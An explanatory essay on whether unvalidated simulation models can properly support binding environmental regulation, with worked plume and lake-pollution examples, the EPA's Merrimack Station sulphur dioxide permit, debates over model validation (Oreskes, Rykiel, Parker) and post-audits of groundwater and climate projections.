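# Unvalidated simulation models as a basis for binding regulation

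## How a simulation model becomes part of a regulation

A simulation model is a set of equations or rules, run on a computer, that imitates how a real system behaves over time or under changed conditions. Government agencies use such models to set pollution limits, judge sites for nuclear waste and choose targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Often an agency has to act before anyone can compare the model's predictions with events, so people must obey, and pay to meet, a limit based on a quantity that nobody has yet observed.

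A model is unvalidated if nobody has compared its predictions of the regulated quantity with independent observations. Such a model may be excellent, but the regulator cannot yet tell. A binding decision is a legally enforceable rule, permit, ban or target, as distinct from advice or a voluntary pledge. Whether unvalidated models can properly support binding decisions is an old question in environmental law, and it now arises again with forecasts of harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Air pollution is a good first example because the steps from equation to legal duty are few enough to work through by hand.

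### From an air quality standard to an emission limit

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a limit on the concentration of sulphur dioxide, a gas that irritates the lungs, in outdoor air. This limit doesn't specify how much of the gas a coal-fired power plant may emit. Someone has to work out how much can leave the plant's stack while keeping the air at ground level within the limit.

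Congress left most of that work to the states in 1970. Kramer (1979) explains in *Air Quality Modeling* that each state had to translate the national standards into emission limits for individual sources. The statute did not expressly authorize modelling for this purpose, but the states could hardly forecast the effect of thousands of sources without it.

The tool for the job is a dispersion model, which computes how a pollutant spreads downwind. In the simplest version, the Gaussian plume, the gas thins out from the plume's centre line along a bell curve, both sideways and vertically. Of the types available in the 1970s, Kramer reports, Gaussian models were the most accurate for a single source. For a point on the ground directly downwind of the stack, the formula is:

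C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

- C is the concentration at ground level, in grams per cubic metre.
- Q is the emission rate, in grams per second.
- u is the wind speed, in metres per second.
- σy and σz are the sideways and vertical spread of the plume at that distance, in metres (the standard deviations of the two bell curves).
- H is the height of the plume's centre line above the ground, in metres.

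The first factor represents dilution, because a stronger wind or a wider plume spreads the same gas through more air. The exponential factor represents how much of the plume has mixed down to the ground.

Suppose the plant emits 1,000 grams per second into a wind of 5 metres per second, with H and σy both at 200 metres. If σz is 100 metres, the first factor is about 3,183 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³) and the exponential is 0.135, so C is about 431 µg/m³. If σz is 150 metres instead, the first factor falls to 2,122 because the plume is deeper, but the exponential triples to 0.411 because more of the gas reaches the ground. C is then about 872 µg/m³.

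The regulator runs this calculation backwards to get a legal emission limit. Concentration is proportional to emissions, so under an illustrative concentration limit of 365 µg/m³, the plant may emit 1,000 × 365/431, or about 847 grams per second, if σz is 100 metres. If σz is 150 metres, it may emit about 418 grams per second. Changing this one uncertain parameter roughly halves the amount the owner may lawfully emit from the same plant.

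With the other values fixed, the predicted concentration peaks at about 965 µg/m³ when σz equals H, and more vertical mixing beyond that point lowers it. The regulator therefore also cannot ensure a cautious estimate by assuming more mixing.

### A real permit

EPA's *Air Plan Approval; New Hampshire; Nonattainment Plan for the Central New Hampshire* (2017) describes how the same steps, with a much larger model, produced the limit for Merrimack Station, a power plant in Bow, New Hampshire. Since 2010, the national standard for sulphur dioxide has been 75 parts per billion over one hour. Compliance is judged by a three-year average of each year's 99th percentile of daily maximum hourly readings, so a single hour above 75 does not by itself violate the standard. The state converted the standard to 196 µg/m³ and subtracted 12.8 µg/m³ to account for sulphur dioxide from other sources, which left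 183.2 µg/m³ for Merrimack.

The state's modellers then ran AERMOD, the dispersion model that EPA prefers at short range. They gave it the dimensions of the stack and buildings, the terrain and two years of weather, and computed concentrations at 6,657 points within 50 kilometres. For the weather, the state used measurements from 1994 and 1995 instead of recent records from an airport 7 kilometres away. It judged, and EPA agreed, that the older measurements, which came from instruments on the plant's own site, better reflected the way the river valley channels the wind.

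The modellers set emissions at one pound per hour and divided 183.2 µg/m³ by the highest relevant concentration that resulted. This gave 2,544 pounds per hour, which EPA calls the "critical emission value". In the model, each pound per hour therefore added about 0.072 µg/m³ at the worst-affected point.

An hourly limit is hard for a plant with fluctuating emissions to meet, so the state then replaced it with an average over seven days of boiler operation and lowered the limit to compensate. To calculate the reduction, it divided the 99th percentile of the seven-day averages in the plant's emission records by the 99th percentile of the hourly values, which gave 0.73. At full load, 2,544 pounds per hour is equivalent to 0.54 pounds per million British thermal units of heat, and 0.73 of that is 0.39. In September 2016 the state wrote 0.39 into a permit, enforceable from the day of issue, and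 a year later EPA proposed to approve the plan based on that limit.

EPA wrote that unusually bad weather could make even a well-designed plan fail, so its task was to judge whether this plan offered "an adequate level of confidence".

### Which of these documents bind

The permit binds the plant's owner. The rules about modelling stand a step further back, and their titles are a poor guide to their legal force. EPA's *Guideline on Air Quality Models; Enhancements to the AERMOD Dispersion Modeling System* (2024) sounds like advice, but the *Guideline* is part of the federal regulations. Where a regulatory programme requires a model, the user must take one from the preferred list or obtain approval for an alternative. (The 2024 changes were due to take effect in January 2025; EPA then put them off to 21 March, according to EPA's *Air Modeling* page.)

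EPA's *Guidance for 1-Hour SO2 Nonattainment Area SIP Submissions* (2014) advises states on the plans they submit for areas that breach the sulphur dioxide standard, and EPA's covering memorandum calls it "non-binding". Yet the method behind the 0.73 comes from this guidance, and EPA wrote in the Merrimack notice that consistency with its modelling recommendations is "generally necessary" for a plan to give reliable enough assurance. A recommended modelling choice can therefore become a legal duty. When an official says that a model merely informs a decision, it is worth checking whether a number from the model ends up in a legally enforceable document.

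### Verification, calibration, validation and skill

People use these words loosely, and a good deal of confusion about models comes from treating one of the checks as another.

Verification means checking that the computer code solves its equations correctly. A program for the plume formula should return 431 µg/m³ for the first set of values above. If it does, the arithmetic is sound, but the equation may still not describe the plume accurately.

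Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches past observations. If a monitor downwind of the example plant records 872 µg/m³, the modeller can reproduce that reading with σz at 150 metres and the wind at 5 metres per second, or with σz at 100 metres and the wind just under 2.5 metres per second. If the owner then offers to raise the plume's centre line from 200 to 250 metres with a taller stack, the model predicts 529 µg/m³ with the first settings and 283 with the second. Under a limit of 365 µg/m³, the regulator would reject the proposal based on the first prediction and accept it based on the second.

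Validation could separate the two by comparing the model's predictions with independent observations, meaning ones the modeller did not use to build or calibrate it. Here that might mean measuring the wind or placing monitors at other distances. EPA distinguishes "reducible" uncertainty, which comes from poor input data, measurement errors and inadequate physics, from "irreducible" uncertainty, which comes from conditions outside the model, such as the exact pattern of turbulence. Because of irreducible uncertainty, even a good dispersion model will mispredict concentrations in individual hours, so EPA judges accuracy by statistics over many observations, such as average bias.

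Skill is a measure of how much better a model predicts than a simple reference forecast. The usual score is:

skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the model / mean squared error of the reference)

Suppose the true concentrations in three hours are 300, 500 and 400 µg/m³. A model predicts 350, 450 and 420, so its squared errors are 2,500, 2,500 and 400, with a mean of 1,800. The reference forecast is the site's long-run average, 350 for every hour, and its mean squared error is about 9,167. The model's skill is 1 − 1,800/9,167, or about 0.80. A perfect model scores 1, and a model as accurate as the reference scores 0. A negative score means the agency would have done better using the reference forecast. The score depends on the choice of reference, and a high score on the data used for calibration is very weak evidence that the model will predict new data well.

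### What anyone can test before the decision

Calling a model unvalidated leaves out something important, namely whether anyone could have validated it in time.

In some cases a model could be tested against measurements, but nobody has done it. Technicians can measure a working power plant's emissions and put monitors around it. EPA does compare a dispersion model with measured air quality before putting it on the preferred list. After that, the *Guideline* doesn't require users to evaluate the model again for a particular application if they follow the conditions for its regulatory use. EPA has decent reasons for this, since it wants consistent practice across the country and suitable evaluation data are scarce. But a model that did well at trial sites may do badly in an unusual valley or on a lakeshore, and this kind of gap was the central issue in the litigation over power plants on Lake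 Erie.

Even where monitors exist, their readings may be a weaker test of a model than they appear. The Merrimack area had two monitors, one of them 1.3 kilometres from the plant, and it met the standard from the 2012–2014 period onwards. This is weak evidence about the model, because the critical prediction was for a plant emitting 2,544 pounds every hour. After fitting equipment to remove sulphur from its exhaust gas, the plant emitted 1,044 tons in 2014, or roughly 240 pounds per hour averaged over the year, though more in the hours when it was running.

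In other cases scientists can measure only quantities related to the one the regulator needs. Ground-level ozone forms when nitrogen oxides react in sunlight with volatile organic compounds, a large family of carbon-based vapours. Scientists can compare a model's ozone levels with today's measurements, but the regulator needs to know how ozone would respond to a cut in emissions that nobody has yet made. *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007), a study of EPA's practice by a National Research Council committee, reports that from the early 1970s to the early 1990s EPA and Congress mostly pursued cuts in organic compounds, with support from successive models. The cuts had little effect on ozone. One major reason was that the emissions estimates fed into the models were far too low; until the late 1980s they left out the vapours that vegetation gives off. When researchers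 added those for Atlanta and the south-eastern United States, the results favoured controls on nitrogen oxides. The committee concluded that in ozone modelling such inputs often matter more than the model's treatment of the atmosphere.

Sometimes the predicted outcome cannot be tested before the decision. A rule for a nuclear waste repository, for example, may limit the radiation dose that people receive thousands of years from now. Engineers can test a steel canister or a rock sample now, so the distinction from the ozone case is not completely clear-cut, but no measurement they can make resembles that future dose.

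These situations put different demands on an agency. If a test was feasible and affordable, the agency owes an explanation for not running it. If only related quantities are open to observation, it owes an argument that success on those carries over to the regulated quantity. Where no relevant test exists, asking for one amounts to asking for no rule, or at least for a rule that does not depend on the forecast. (Some critics hold that nobody can fully validate a model of a natural system even with plentiful data.)

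### Why agencies use models at all

The National Research Council committee gives mostly practical reasons for EPA's use of models. EPA must project the effects of its policies before they happen, and it cannot measure everything. Collecting a complete set of measurements usually takes too long or costs too much, and sometimes it would be unethical, since no agency may let a plant pollute a town to find out how much harm results.

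An alternative to basing a rule on a model is a technology-based rule, which requires polluters to install a given kind of equipment, or to match the performance of plants that have it, whatever the effect on the environment. Much US regulation took this form in the 1970s, when few sophisticated models existed. The National Research Council committee points out that the need for a forecast depends on the goal of the policy. Someone has to predict what the air will be like if the law promises air of a certain quality, but not if the goal is simply to cut emissions. For hazardous air pollutants, regulators working from estimates of risk produced few rules, largely because data and models linking emissions to illness were inadequate. In 1990 Congress told EPA to begin with technology-based rules instead and assess the remaining risk later.

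### Models as "answer machines"

*Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation* (Wagner, Fisher and Pascual 2010), by two law professors and an EPA official, argues that US policymakers too often treat models as "answer machines". The paper says officials expect a model to deliver a decisive fact and regard any remaining uncertainty as a defect in the model, when it is a normal feature of science. One of its main examples is the Clean Air Act, under which expensive obligations rest on the output of air quality models, and the process allows no middle ground between a model that generates the single answer and one that doesn't. The paper also cites repeated complaints that the EPA presents health risk estimates as single numbers without error bars.

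This criticism fits Merrimack only in part. The figure of 2,544 pounds per hour has four significant digits and no error bars. But a permit must contain a definite number, or nobody could tell whether the owner had complied, so the figure is little evidence of what officials believed when they set it. EPA said openly that the plan might fail. The state's inputs were also cautious. It rounded the standard down from 196.4 to 196 µg/m³, subtracted the highest of its background values and left off an optional setting that might have lowered the predicted concentrations. The criticism applies more strongly to the way this caution is scattered, because a reader of the notice can see several small margins of safety but cannot tell whether together they cover the error in the model.

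Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that officials do not always err, and mention EPA's use of several models side by side to gauge the uncertainty in how mercury builds up in fish. The National Research Council committee had already observed that people, especially those close to modelling, were shifting from seeing models as "truth" to seeing them as tools, but it conceded that the regulatory process often requires "the answer".

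An official who rejects a model because it is full of assumptions and judgement calls makes the opposite error and also misunderstands the model. Wagner and colleagues think this error is less common but just as harmful. In the plume example, an official who finds that the lawful limit could be 847 or 418 grams per second still learns that vertical mixing matters more than almost anything else about the site, that measuring it would be worth the cost, and that the present 1,000 grams per second is too much under either limit.

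## Why a model's reliability cannot be proved before it is used

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made the best-known argument that nobody can validate a model of a natural system. In their *Science* paper, *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, they objected to earth scientists calling their models "verified" and "validated", particularly where public safety was at stake.

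They call a model "verified" only if it has been shown to be true, which takes more than correct code, and they argue that nobody can show this for a model of nature. They accept that a computer program may be "valid" in the modest sense of having no known flaws, but this doesn't make its results for a particular site reliable.

### Open systems and matching data

The argument starts from closed systems, in which no relevant factor is left out. Mathematical proofs are the standard example. In other systems, an honest statement can fail because it omitted something. Oreskes and colleagues imagine an author who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise a paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete, but it would be odd to call it false.

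Models of nature are incomplete in the same way. A groundwater model needs a value for how easily water passes through each block of rock, and a block may be kilometres across. Hydrologists measure this at much smaller scales and only in some places, and drilling enough holes to fill the gaps could change the flow itself. The observations used to test a model also rest on assumptions. Geochemists, for example, often assume that the minerals in a rock have reached equilibrium with the water around them, although many rocks show signs that they haven't. Oreskes, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, adds that modellers may have framed the problem wrongly or chosen equations that describe nature only roughly. She calls such models "open", but not as a criticism, since even the odds in a card game depend on the assumption that nobody cheats.

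If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the main theory or in one of the extra assumptions used to make the prediction. Oreskes's example is stellar parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers looked for it and found none, and many therefore rejected Copernicus's theory. In fact, the stars were too far away for the instruments of the time to detect the shift.

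A model's agreement with measurements is harder to interpret than its failure to match them, because several models can produce the same output and errors inside a model can cancel. The ozone models of the 1980s used emissions estimates that were too low, yet they agreed well with measured ozone levels by any statistical method. According to the National Research Council committee, this was only because the models' errors tended to cancel. This matters for regulation because errors that cancel at today's emissions may not cancel after emissions are cut.

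Treating a match between a model's output and the data as proof that the model is right is the fallacy of "affirming the consequent", because a wrong model can also match the data. Similarly, if an author works at her desk whenever it rains, finding her there does not prove that it is raining, since she may work there on dry days too. Oreskes and colleagues call a match confirmation, and accept that a model is more likely to be right as it passes more tests of more kinds.

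Modellers often take the sensible precaution of calibrating a model on part of their data and testing it against the rest. Oreskes and colleagues report that the model typically does badly on this test at first, and that the modellers respond by adjusting its parameters again. This means that the data held back for testing have also been used for calibration.

Adding detail doesn't solve the problem either, because each new process brings parameters that someone must estimate. Oreskes cites O'Neill's 1973 analysis of models that trace radioactive substances through ecosystems. With more variables, the bias due to any one of them shrank, but measurement errors accumulated and the predictions became more uncertain. People may trust a more realistic model more, even though it is harder to test.

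### When regulators ask for a certificate

In *Evaluation (not validation) of quantitative models*, Oreskes (1998) applied the argument to policy, where scientists faced growing demands to attest that models predict reliably. She claimed that nobody can demonstrate the predictive reliability of a model of a complex natural system before it is used.

Her example is lead in the environment. Scientists don't fully understand how the body processes lead, and they can't easily measure how much a particular child swallows. They use measurements taken at one time to estimate exposure over years, and they assume the system will stay stable. More sampling would narrow some of these gaps, but samples taken today can't show that conditions will stay the same.

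Requiring a model to be certified as reliable can also bias how it is tested. Oreskes and colleagues mention scientists working on nuclear waste repositories who defined the first step of validation as devising a strategy for demonstrating compliance with the regulations, which assumes compliance before testing for it.

Oreskes also cites the Ptolemaic system, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe and still matched observations. She remarks that if astronomers had been able to run it on a computer, they would have been justified in calling it validated. But the example also shows that a wrong model can be useful, since the system would have served an astronomer who only wanted to know where Mars would be next month.

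### Two curves through the same record

Suppose a lake contains 1 unit of a pollutant, and over ten years monitors record a rise of about 5% a year. One modeller assumes that growth continues at a constant rate:

A(t) = e^(0.05t)

Another assumes that growth slows as the pollutant approaches a ceiling of 20 units, a pattern called logistic growth:

B(t) = 20 / (1 + 19e^(−0.0526t))

Both curves start at 1. The rate in B is slightly higher, at 0.0526, because a lake already a twentieth of the way to its ceiling grows a twentieth more slowly, which makes the starting rate about 0.05 (0.0526 × 0.95).

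| Year | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.01 |
| 50 | 12.2 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 148 | 18.2 | 8.2 |

At year 10 the curves differ by 0.8%, which is less than many monitors could detect. Testing them against the last five years of data, held back for that purpose, won't show which is right, because both pass. By year 100 they differ about eightfold. If the legal limit is 50 units, the lake exceeds it in year 78 under curve A but never does under curve B.

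The ceiling of 20 is nearly arbitrary. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 40 and a rate of 0.0513 also comes within 1% of the other two at year 10 but reaches about 32 at year 100. Ten years of data contain almost no information about the ceiling because the lake has stayed far below it.

This is structural uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether a model has the right equations rather than the right parameter values. Waiting would reduce it slowly, because A is only 4% above B at year 20 and 10% above it at year 30. Knowing the mechanism, which curve-fitting alone can't reveal, could settle the matter sooner, for instance if someone showed that the lake's outflow carries away more of the pollutant as the concentration rises.

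### Forecasts that events cannot check

In the lake example, the system keeps following one equation. Real systems can move outside the range of conditions in the calibration data, and systems that depend on human choices are particularly likely to do so. According to *The state of macro-energy systems research*, a review of models of large energy systems, decisions about economics and policy are far less likely than physical processes to follow fixed laws. Even a hindcast, which runs the model over a past period with a known outcome, is hard to do properly, because the modeller would need to know what information each decision-maker had at the time.

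The rule itself also makes the forecast harder to check. Suppose the regulator believes curve A and makes factories cut their discharges, and a century later the lake contains 18 units. That measurement is consistent both with supporters' claim that the rule worked and with opponents' claim that the pollutant would have leveled off anyway, as in curve B, and the factories paid for nothing.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, describes the same problem for climate models, which scientists run under several scenarios of future emissions even though at most one will come about. The regulator can rerun the model with the discharges that actually occurred, or look at a similar lake where no rule applied. But she can't observe this lake without the rule, so she can't directly check the forecast that justified the rule.

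In his 1972 essay "Science and Trans-Science", the physicist Alvin Weinberg called questions of this kind trans-scientific, meaning that they can be asked of science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent. A direct experiment is possible in principle, but nobody will ever run it because it would need about eight billion mice.

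Weinberg's category of trans-scientific questions is useful as long as officials don't apply it too broadly. Better instruments or theory can make such a question answerable by science, and a question isn't trans-scientific just because testing it would have been expensive.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Oreskes and colleagues concede that "we can never verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind". Their logical point therefore applies to every general claim about nature, including those engineers use to design bridges. No number of past cases guarantees the next one, which is known as the problem of induction. If this were enough to disqualify a model from supporting a rule, it would also disqualify the engineering claims that support building codes.

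The argument makes more sense as a claim about degree. Oreskes observes that successful prediction has generally been limited to short, repetitive systems with few measurable variables, and that it usually came after scientists had corrected earlier failures. A weather forecaster and someone modelling a waste repository over thousands of years both face the problem of induction, but the forecaster can build up a track record by checking predictions every day, while the modeller will never find out how theirs turned out.

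The logical argument in the 1994 article therefore matters less than its reputation suggests. Two practical problems are more serious for a regulator. A model can fit the data well and still contain errors, and the repeated tests that would expose those errors are often missing.

### Validation as fitness for a stated use

Another reply is that the critics expect validation to do something it was never meant to do. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, defines a validated model as one that is acceptable for its intended use because it meets specified performance requirements. The modeller must state the purpose, criteria and context. For example, a model of vegetation on Mount St Helens might be valid for the periods between eruptions but useless for the regrowth after one.

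By this definition people validate models all the time, and Rykiel points to the many working devices engineers have built despite philosophical doubts. He is also right that changing the vocabulary achieves little, because dictionaries list "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms. He would rather teach policymakers the technical meaning of "validate".

Choosing the criteria is the hard part. Rykiel admits that ecologists had no agreed criteria, and suggests as a start that a model's most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. He accepts that any such figure would be a convention, like the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

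Oreskes and colleagues had already asked who decides what is acceptable. They were responding to the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who had proposed that if the data are too uncertain for a model to meet a performance criterion, the modeller should change the criterion to something more plausible. That may be reasonable in research, but in regulation it allows an agency to relax the criterion until its model meets it. Oreskes and colleagues also object that a model "adequate" for showing compliance with a regulation is only as good as the regulation.

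Rykiel says that modellers must validate a model again if its context changes, and binding rules are often meant to change the context. Modellers who have validated the lake model under uncontrolled discharges would have to validate it again under controlled ones, and they can't do so until the rule is in force.

### Adequacy for purpose

Parker, a philosopher of science, defines fitness for use more exactly. In her stronger sense, a model is adequate for a purpose if a given type of user, applying it by a given method in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose. Her example is a storm surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict whether the sea at particular places will exceed a hazardous level within 48 hours.

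She disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues about what a successful test confirms. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, so it makes little sense to speak of confirming a model as a whole. Doing so can also mislead, since people who think a model is confirmed may trust it on untested questions. Tests should address the hypothesis that a model is adequate for a particular purpose. If either lake curve is right, both are adequate for forecasting year 12 to within 2%, but that success is no reason to trust either for year 100.

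An evaluator can sometimes test a model's adequacy directly by checking a sample of the uses in question, but often she can't. For example, nobody wants to wait for a breach at a nuclear reactor to learn whether a model correctly predicts how the radioactive material spreads. The evaluator can instead test the model on other materials in other places, but if those places are flat and the reactor is in hilly country, success there is only weak evidence that the model will be accurate at the reactor.

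Parker's main worked case shows how much still depends on judgement. Haasnoot and colleagues (2014) built a model to rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to the end of the century. They checked whether it put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by plausible amounts. They concluded that the model was fit for purpose, but Parker notes that they didn't explain why passing these tests was enough.

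Critics object that this approach faults models for their users' mistakes, since even a very accurate model counts as inadequate if its users misapply it. Parker answers that the model is judged inadequate only for that use, and that scientists often need to know whether a model will work when its actual users apply it. Regulators need to know this too. The review *Modelling Exposure by Spraying Activities*, which covers models of workers' exposure to sprayed chemicals, includes a check on whether different users reach the same conclusions about safety.

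A more serious objection, from the philosopher Joel Katzav, is that evaluators will often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for long-term climate predictions. He therefore doubts that the standard is useful, and would ask instead whether the model reveals "real possibilities", roughly outcomes that we have no good reason to rule out. Parker replies that revealing possibilities is itself a purpose, and an easier one to meet. If evaluators can't tell whether a model meets even that purpose, she regards this as an unfortunate limit on what we know, not a fault in her account.

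Her reply works for science but creates a problem in law, because a permit needs a single number and a list of possible concentrations doesn't supply one. Regulators can still use a model to answer a less demanding question. The plume model, for instance, was adequate for showing that the plant emitted too much under either assumption about vertical mixing, though not for fixing the lawful limit.

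### Evaluation over a model's whole life

Environmental modellers have largely stopped looking for a single test that a model has to pass only once. According to the National Research Council committee, the term "validation" gave way to "history matching", then to "quality assurance" and finally to "evaluation", which does not presuppose a result. The committee wants evaluation to continue through four stages: identifying the problem, forming a conceptual model, building the computational model and applying it.

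Later work rarely corrects mistakes made in the early stages. In the lake example, whether a ceiling exists is a conceptual question, and tuning the growth rate cannot answer it. The committee reports that the EPA traditionally began evaluation only at the building and application stages, and that review panels often accept a model's key assumptions before starting their review. Limited evidence from groundwater modelling suggests that new data invalidate the conceptual model in 20–30% of analyses.

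The committee lists twelve elements of evaluation. The main ones catch different faults:

| Element | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the science and assumptions | Equations that conflict with accepted theory; use outside the model's limits | A process that nobody has recognized |
| Code tests against hand calculations or known solutions | Programming mistakes and gross numerical errors | Correctly solved equations that describe the wrong system |
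| Checks on data | Poor measurements and gaps in the record | Future conditions unlike the record |
| Comparison with observations | Failure to reproduce the past | Cancelling errors; rival models that fit equally well |
| Comparison with other models | Results that depend on one team's choices | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis | The inputs that matter most, and how far they could move the result | Errors in equations that nobody varied |
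| Peer review | Weak reasoning, poor documentation and unsuitable methods | Flaws in assumptions that the reviewers took as given |

The committee warns that code tests guard only against gross deficiencies. It quotes the EPA's experience that programs in wide use for over a decade still ran into conditions that made their solutions unstable. Linked models, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input, are even harder to check because they have few simple cases with known answers.

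The committee also lists transparency, which conflicts with completeness. One regulatory modeller told the committee that stakeholders press for more detail so that the model represents their concerns, even where the detail doesn't affect the results. The extra parameters make the model harder for outsiders to follow, and there may be too few observations to calibrate them.

The EPA's non-binding 2009 guidance on developing, evaluating and applying environmental models takes a similar approach. It recommends peer review, data quality planning, comparison with measurements, and analysis of sensitivity and uncertainty, and it uses the word "corroboration" rather than "validation". It keeps the "graded approach" of an earlier EPA draft, under which the effort spent on evaluation should suit the decision.

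The EPA sets acceptability criteria for some air quality applications, but the committee found few cases in which a formal statistical test had played a substantial part in evaluating a regulatory model. It also doubted that such tests would reveal much about whether a model suits a particular use. An agency can therefore evaluate a model thoroughly without an agreed standard for passing, and a company that objects to the resulting limit may have no failed test to cite.

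## What was found when models' predictions were checked later

A post-audit compares a model's predictions with what happened, usually many years later. It comes too late to inform the decision that relied on the forecast, but a collection of post-audits can show how far to trust similar models. Hydrologists and climate scientists have carried out some of the most informative post-audits, with very different results.

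### Water levels in Arizona and Nebraska

In a 1968 study for the US Geological Survey, T. W. Anderson calibrated a model of groundwater in central Arizona on about 40 years of data ending in 1964, then used it to forecast how far water levels would fall over the next ten years. *Predictive accuracy of a ground-water model* (Konikow, 1986) compared the forecast with measurements from 77 wells and found a poor correlation. On average, the predicted declines were 73 feet too large, and the errors had a standard deviation of 47 feet.

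The forecast had assumed much more pumping than took place, and Konikow found that this could account for the average error. But the largest errors in water levels did not occur where the pumping figures were most wrong. Correctly forecasting total pumping would therefore have removed the average error but left a scatter of roughly 47 feet in the errors between wells. Konikow suspected the model itself, which treated a three-dimensional aquifer as two-dimensional and ignored the sinking of the land.

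A 1965 forecast for the Blue River basin in Nebraska predicted water levels for 1982. USGS's *Sustainability of Ground-Water Resources* describes the predicted and measured declines as somewhat similar in size. However, the forecasters had greatly underestimated the demand for irrigation. Alley and Emery (1986), in *Groundwater model of the Blue River basin, Nebraska*, concluded that the model overestimated the declines even though it used too low a figure for net withdrawals.

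Other errors had offset the error in pumping. The model's storage coefficient, which sets how much water the aquifer releases for each foot of decline, was apparently too low. The model also seems to have underestimated how much of the pumped water came at the expense of streams. A simplified version of the calculation is:

decline = (pumping − water drawn from streams) / storage coefficient

Pumping and stream water are measured here in metres of depth, as if spread evenly over the basin. Suppose a forecaster assumes 1 metre of pumping, no water from streams and a storage coefficient of 0.1. She predicts that the water level will fall 10 metres. It does, but pumping is actually 2.5 metres, streams supply 0.5 metres and the coefficient is 0.2. If she then corrects only the pumping figure, her prediction becomes 25 metres.

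USGS reports that the real model, given the actual withdrawals, would also have predicted much larger declines than the wells showed. A regulator who wants to limit pumping needs to know how the aquifer responds to a given amount of it, and the model had that wrong, so the agreement in 1982 would have reassured her without good reason.

According to USGS, post-audits commonly show that the calibration period was too short to capture important features of the system. Some processes have little effect when pumping is low and leave almost no trace in the data, but they can become important when pumping increases. By 1965, a significant decline had occurred only in the northern part of the Blue River basin.

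A better fit to past data may not improve a model's predictions much. *Revisiting "An Exercise in Groundwater Model Calibration and Prediction" after 30 years* (2019) describes an exercise published in 1988, in which graduate students calibrated a model by trial and error and then predicted water levels in wells after changes to a river. Many of the system's properties were known, so the forecasts were unusually easy to judge. Their quality was unrelated to how well the students had calibrated the model. This was one artificial exercise with manual calibration, but it supports the suspicion that a regulator learns little from a good calibration score.

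### How often new data overturn the concept

In *Ground-water models cannot be validated* (1992), Konikow and Bredehoeft drew on case histories from the Dakota Aquifer in South Dakota, salt beds in New Mexico and the upper Coachella Valley in California. They argued that calibration doesn't produce a unique solution, that the models' predictive accuracy is limited, and that hydrologists should stop using the words "validation" and "verification". The three cases can illustrate that argument but can't show how often groundwater models fail.

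Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, gave a rate of 20–30% for how often new data invalidate the conceptual model, and the National Research Council committee later used this figure. Bredehoeft calls such an event a "surprise".

The evidence for this figure is thin, and Bredehoeft himself called it limited. An editorial by Voss (2005) gives roughly 25%, but Voss and the committee were both restating Bredehoeft's claim, so the three publications amount to one piece of evidence. Even a random sample would leave a wide margin of error unless it was large. If 8 of 32 randomly chosen analyses had surprises, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 13% to 42%.

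The estimate is also biased in both directions. Hydrologists are more likely to write up a case in which the conceptual model proved wrong than one in which it held up, which pushes the rate up. But errors go undetected when nobody collects new data, for example by drilling another well, which pushes it down. The estimate is good enough to show that conceptual errors aren't rare, but 25% shouldn't be used as the probability that a particular model is wrong.

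Bredehoeft recommends collecting as much data as is feasible, by several methods, and staying open to a different conceptual model. He doesn't conclude that groundwater models are unusable, but he says the uncertainty is worse for long-term predictions.

### Separating physics from scenario in climate projections

Climate scientists have a more systematic sample of past predictions. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched the literature up to the early 1990s for projections of both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide concentrations. They found 14 in 11 papers and added the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

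The 17 projections date from 1970 to 2001. Hausfather and colleagues compared each with five records of the global average surface temperature, from the year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. This is a stricter test than a hindcast because modellers sometimes use the past record to tune a model. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two warming rates included zero. Ten of the 17 met this criterion, while four had predicted too much warming and three too little.

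A temperature projection can fail because the model has the physics wrong or because the modeller guessed wrongly about future emissions. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues used radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre (W/m²). They estimated how much warming went with each unit of forcing, in the projection and in the real world, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide:

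implied warming for doubled CO2 = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of 3.7 W/m². Suppose real-world forcing rises by 1 W/m² and the temperature rises by 0.5°C. Multiplying the warming per unit of forcing by 3.7 gives 1.85°C for doubled carbon dioxide. If a modeller assumed that forcing would rise by 2 W/m² and predicted 1°C of warming, the projection would be wrong by a factor of two, but the same calculation would still give 1.85°C, because the error came from the forcing scenario and not the model's physics.

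This is a comparison of ratios. Nobody reran the old models with the emissions that actually occurred, although people sometimes describe the result that way. On this test 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The two tests combine as follows:

| | Ratio consistent | Ratio inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Warming consistent | 9 | 1 |
| Warming inconsistent | 5 | 2 |

Five projections that had failed the first test passed the second, but J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection passed only the first. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to extra carbon dioxide, which ignores the heat that the ocean absorbs. This made their warming per unit of forcing too high or nearly so. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing low. As in Nebraska, the predictions came out about right partly because the errors offset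 each other.

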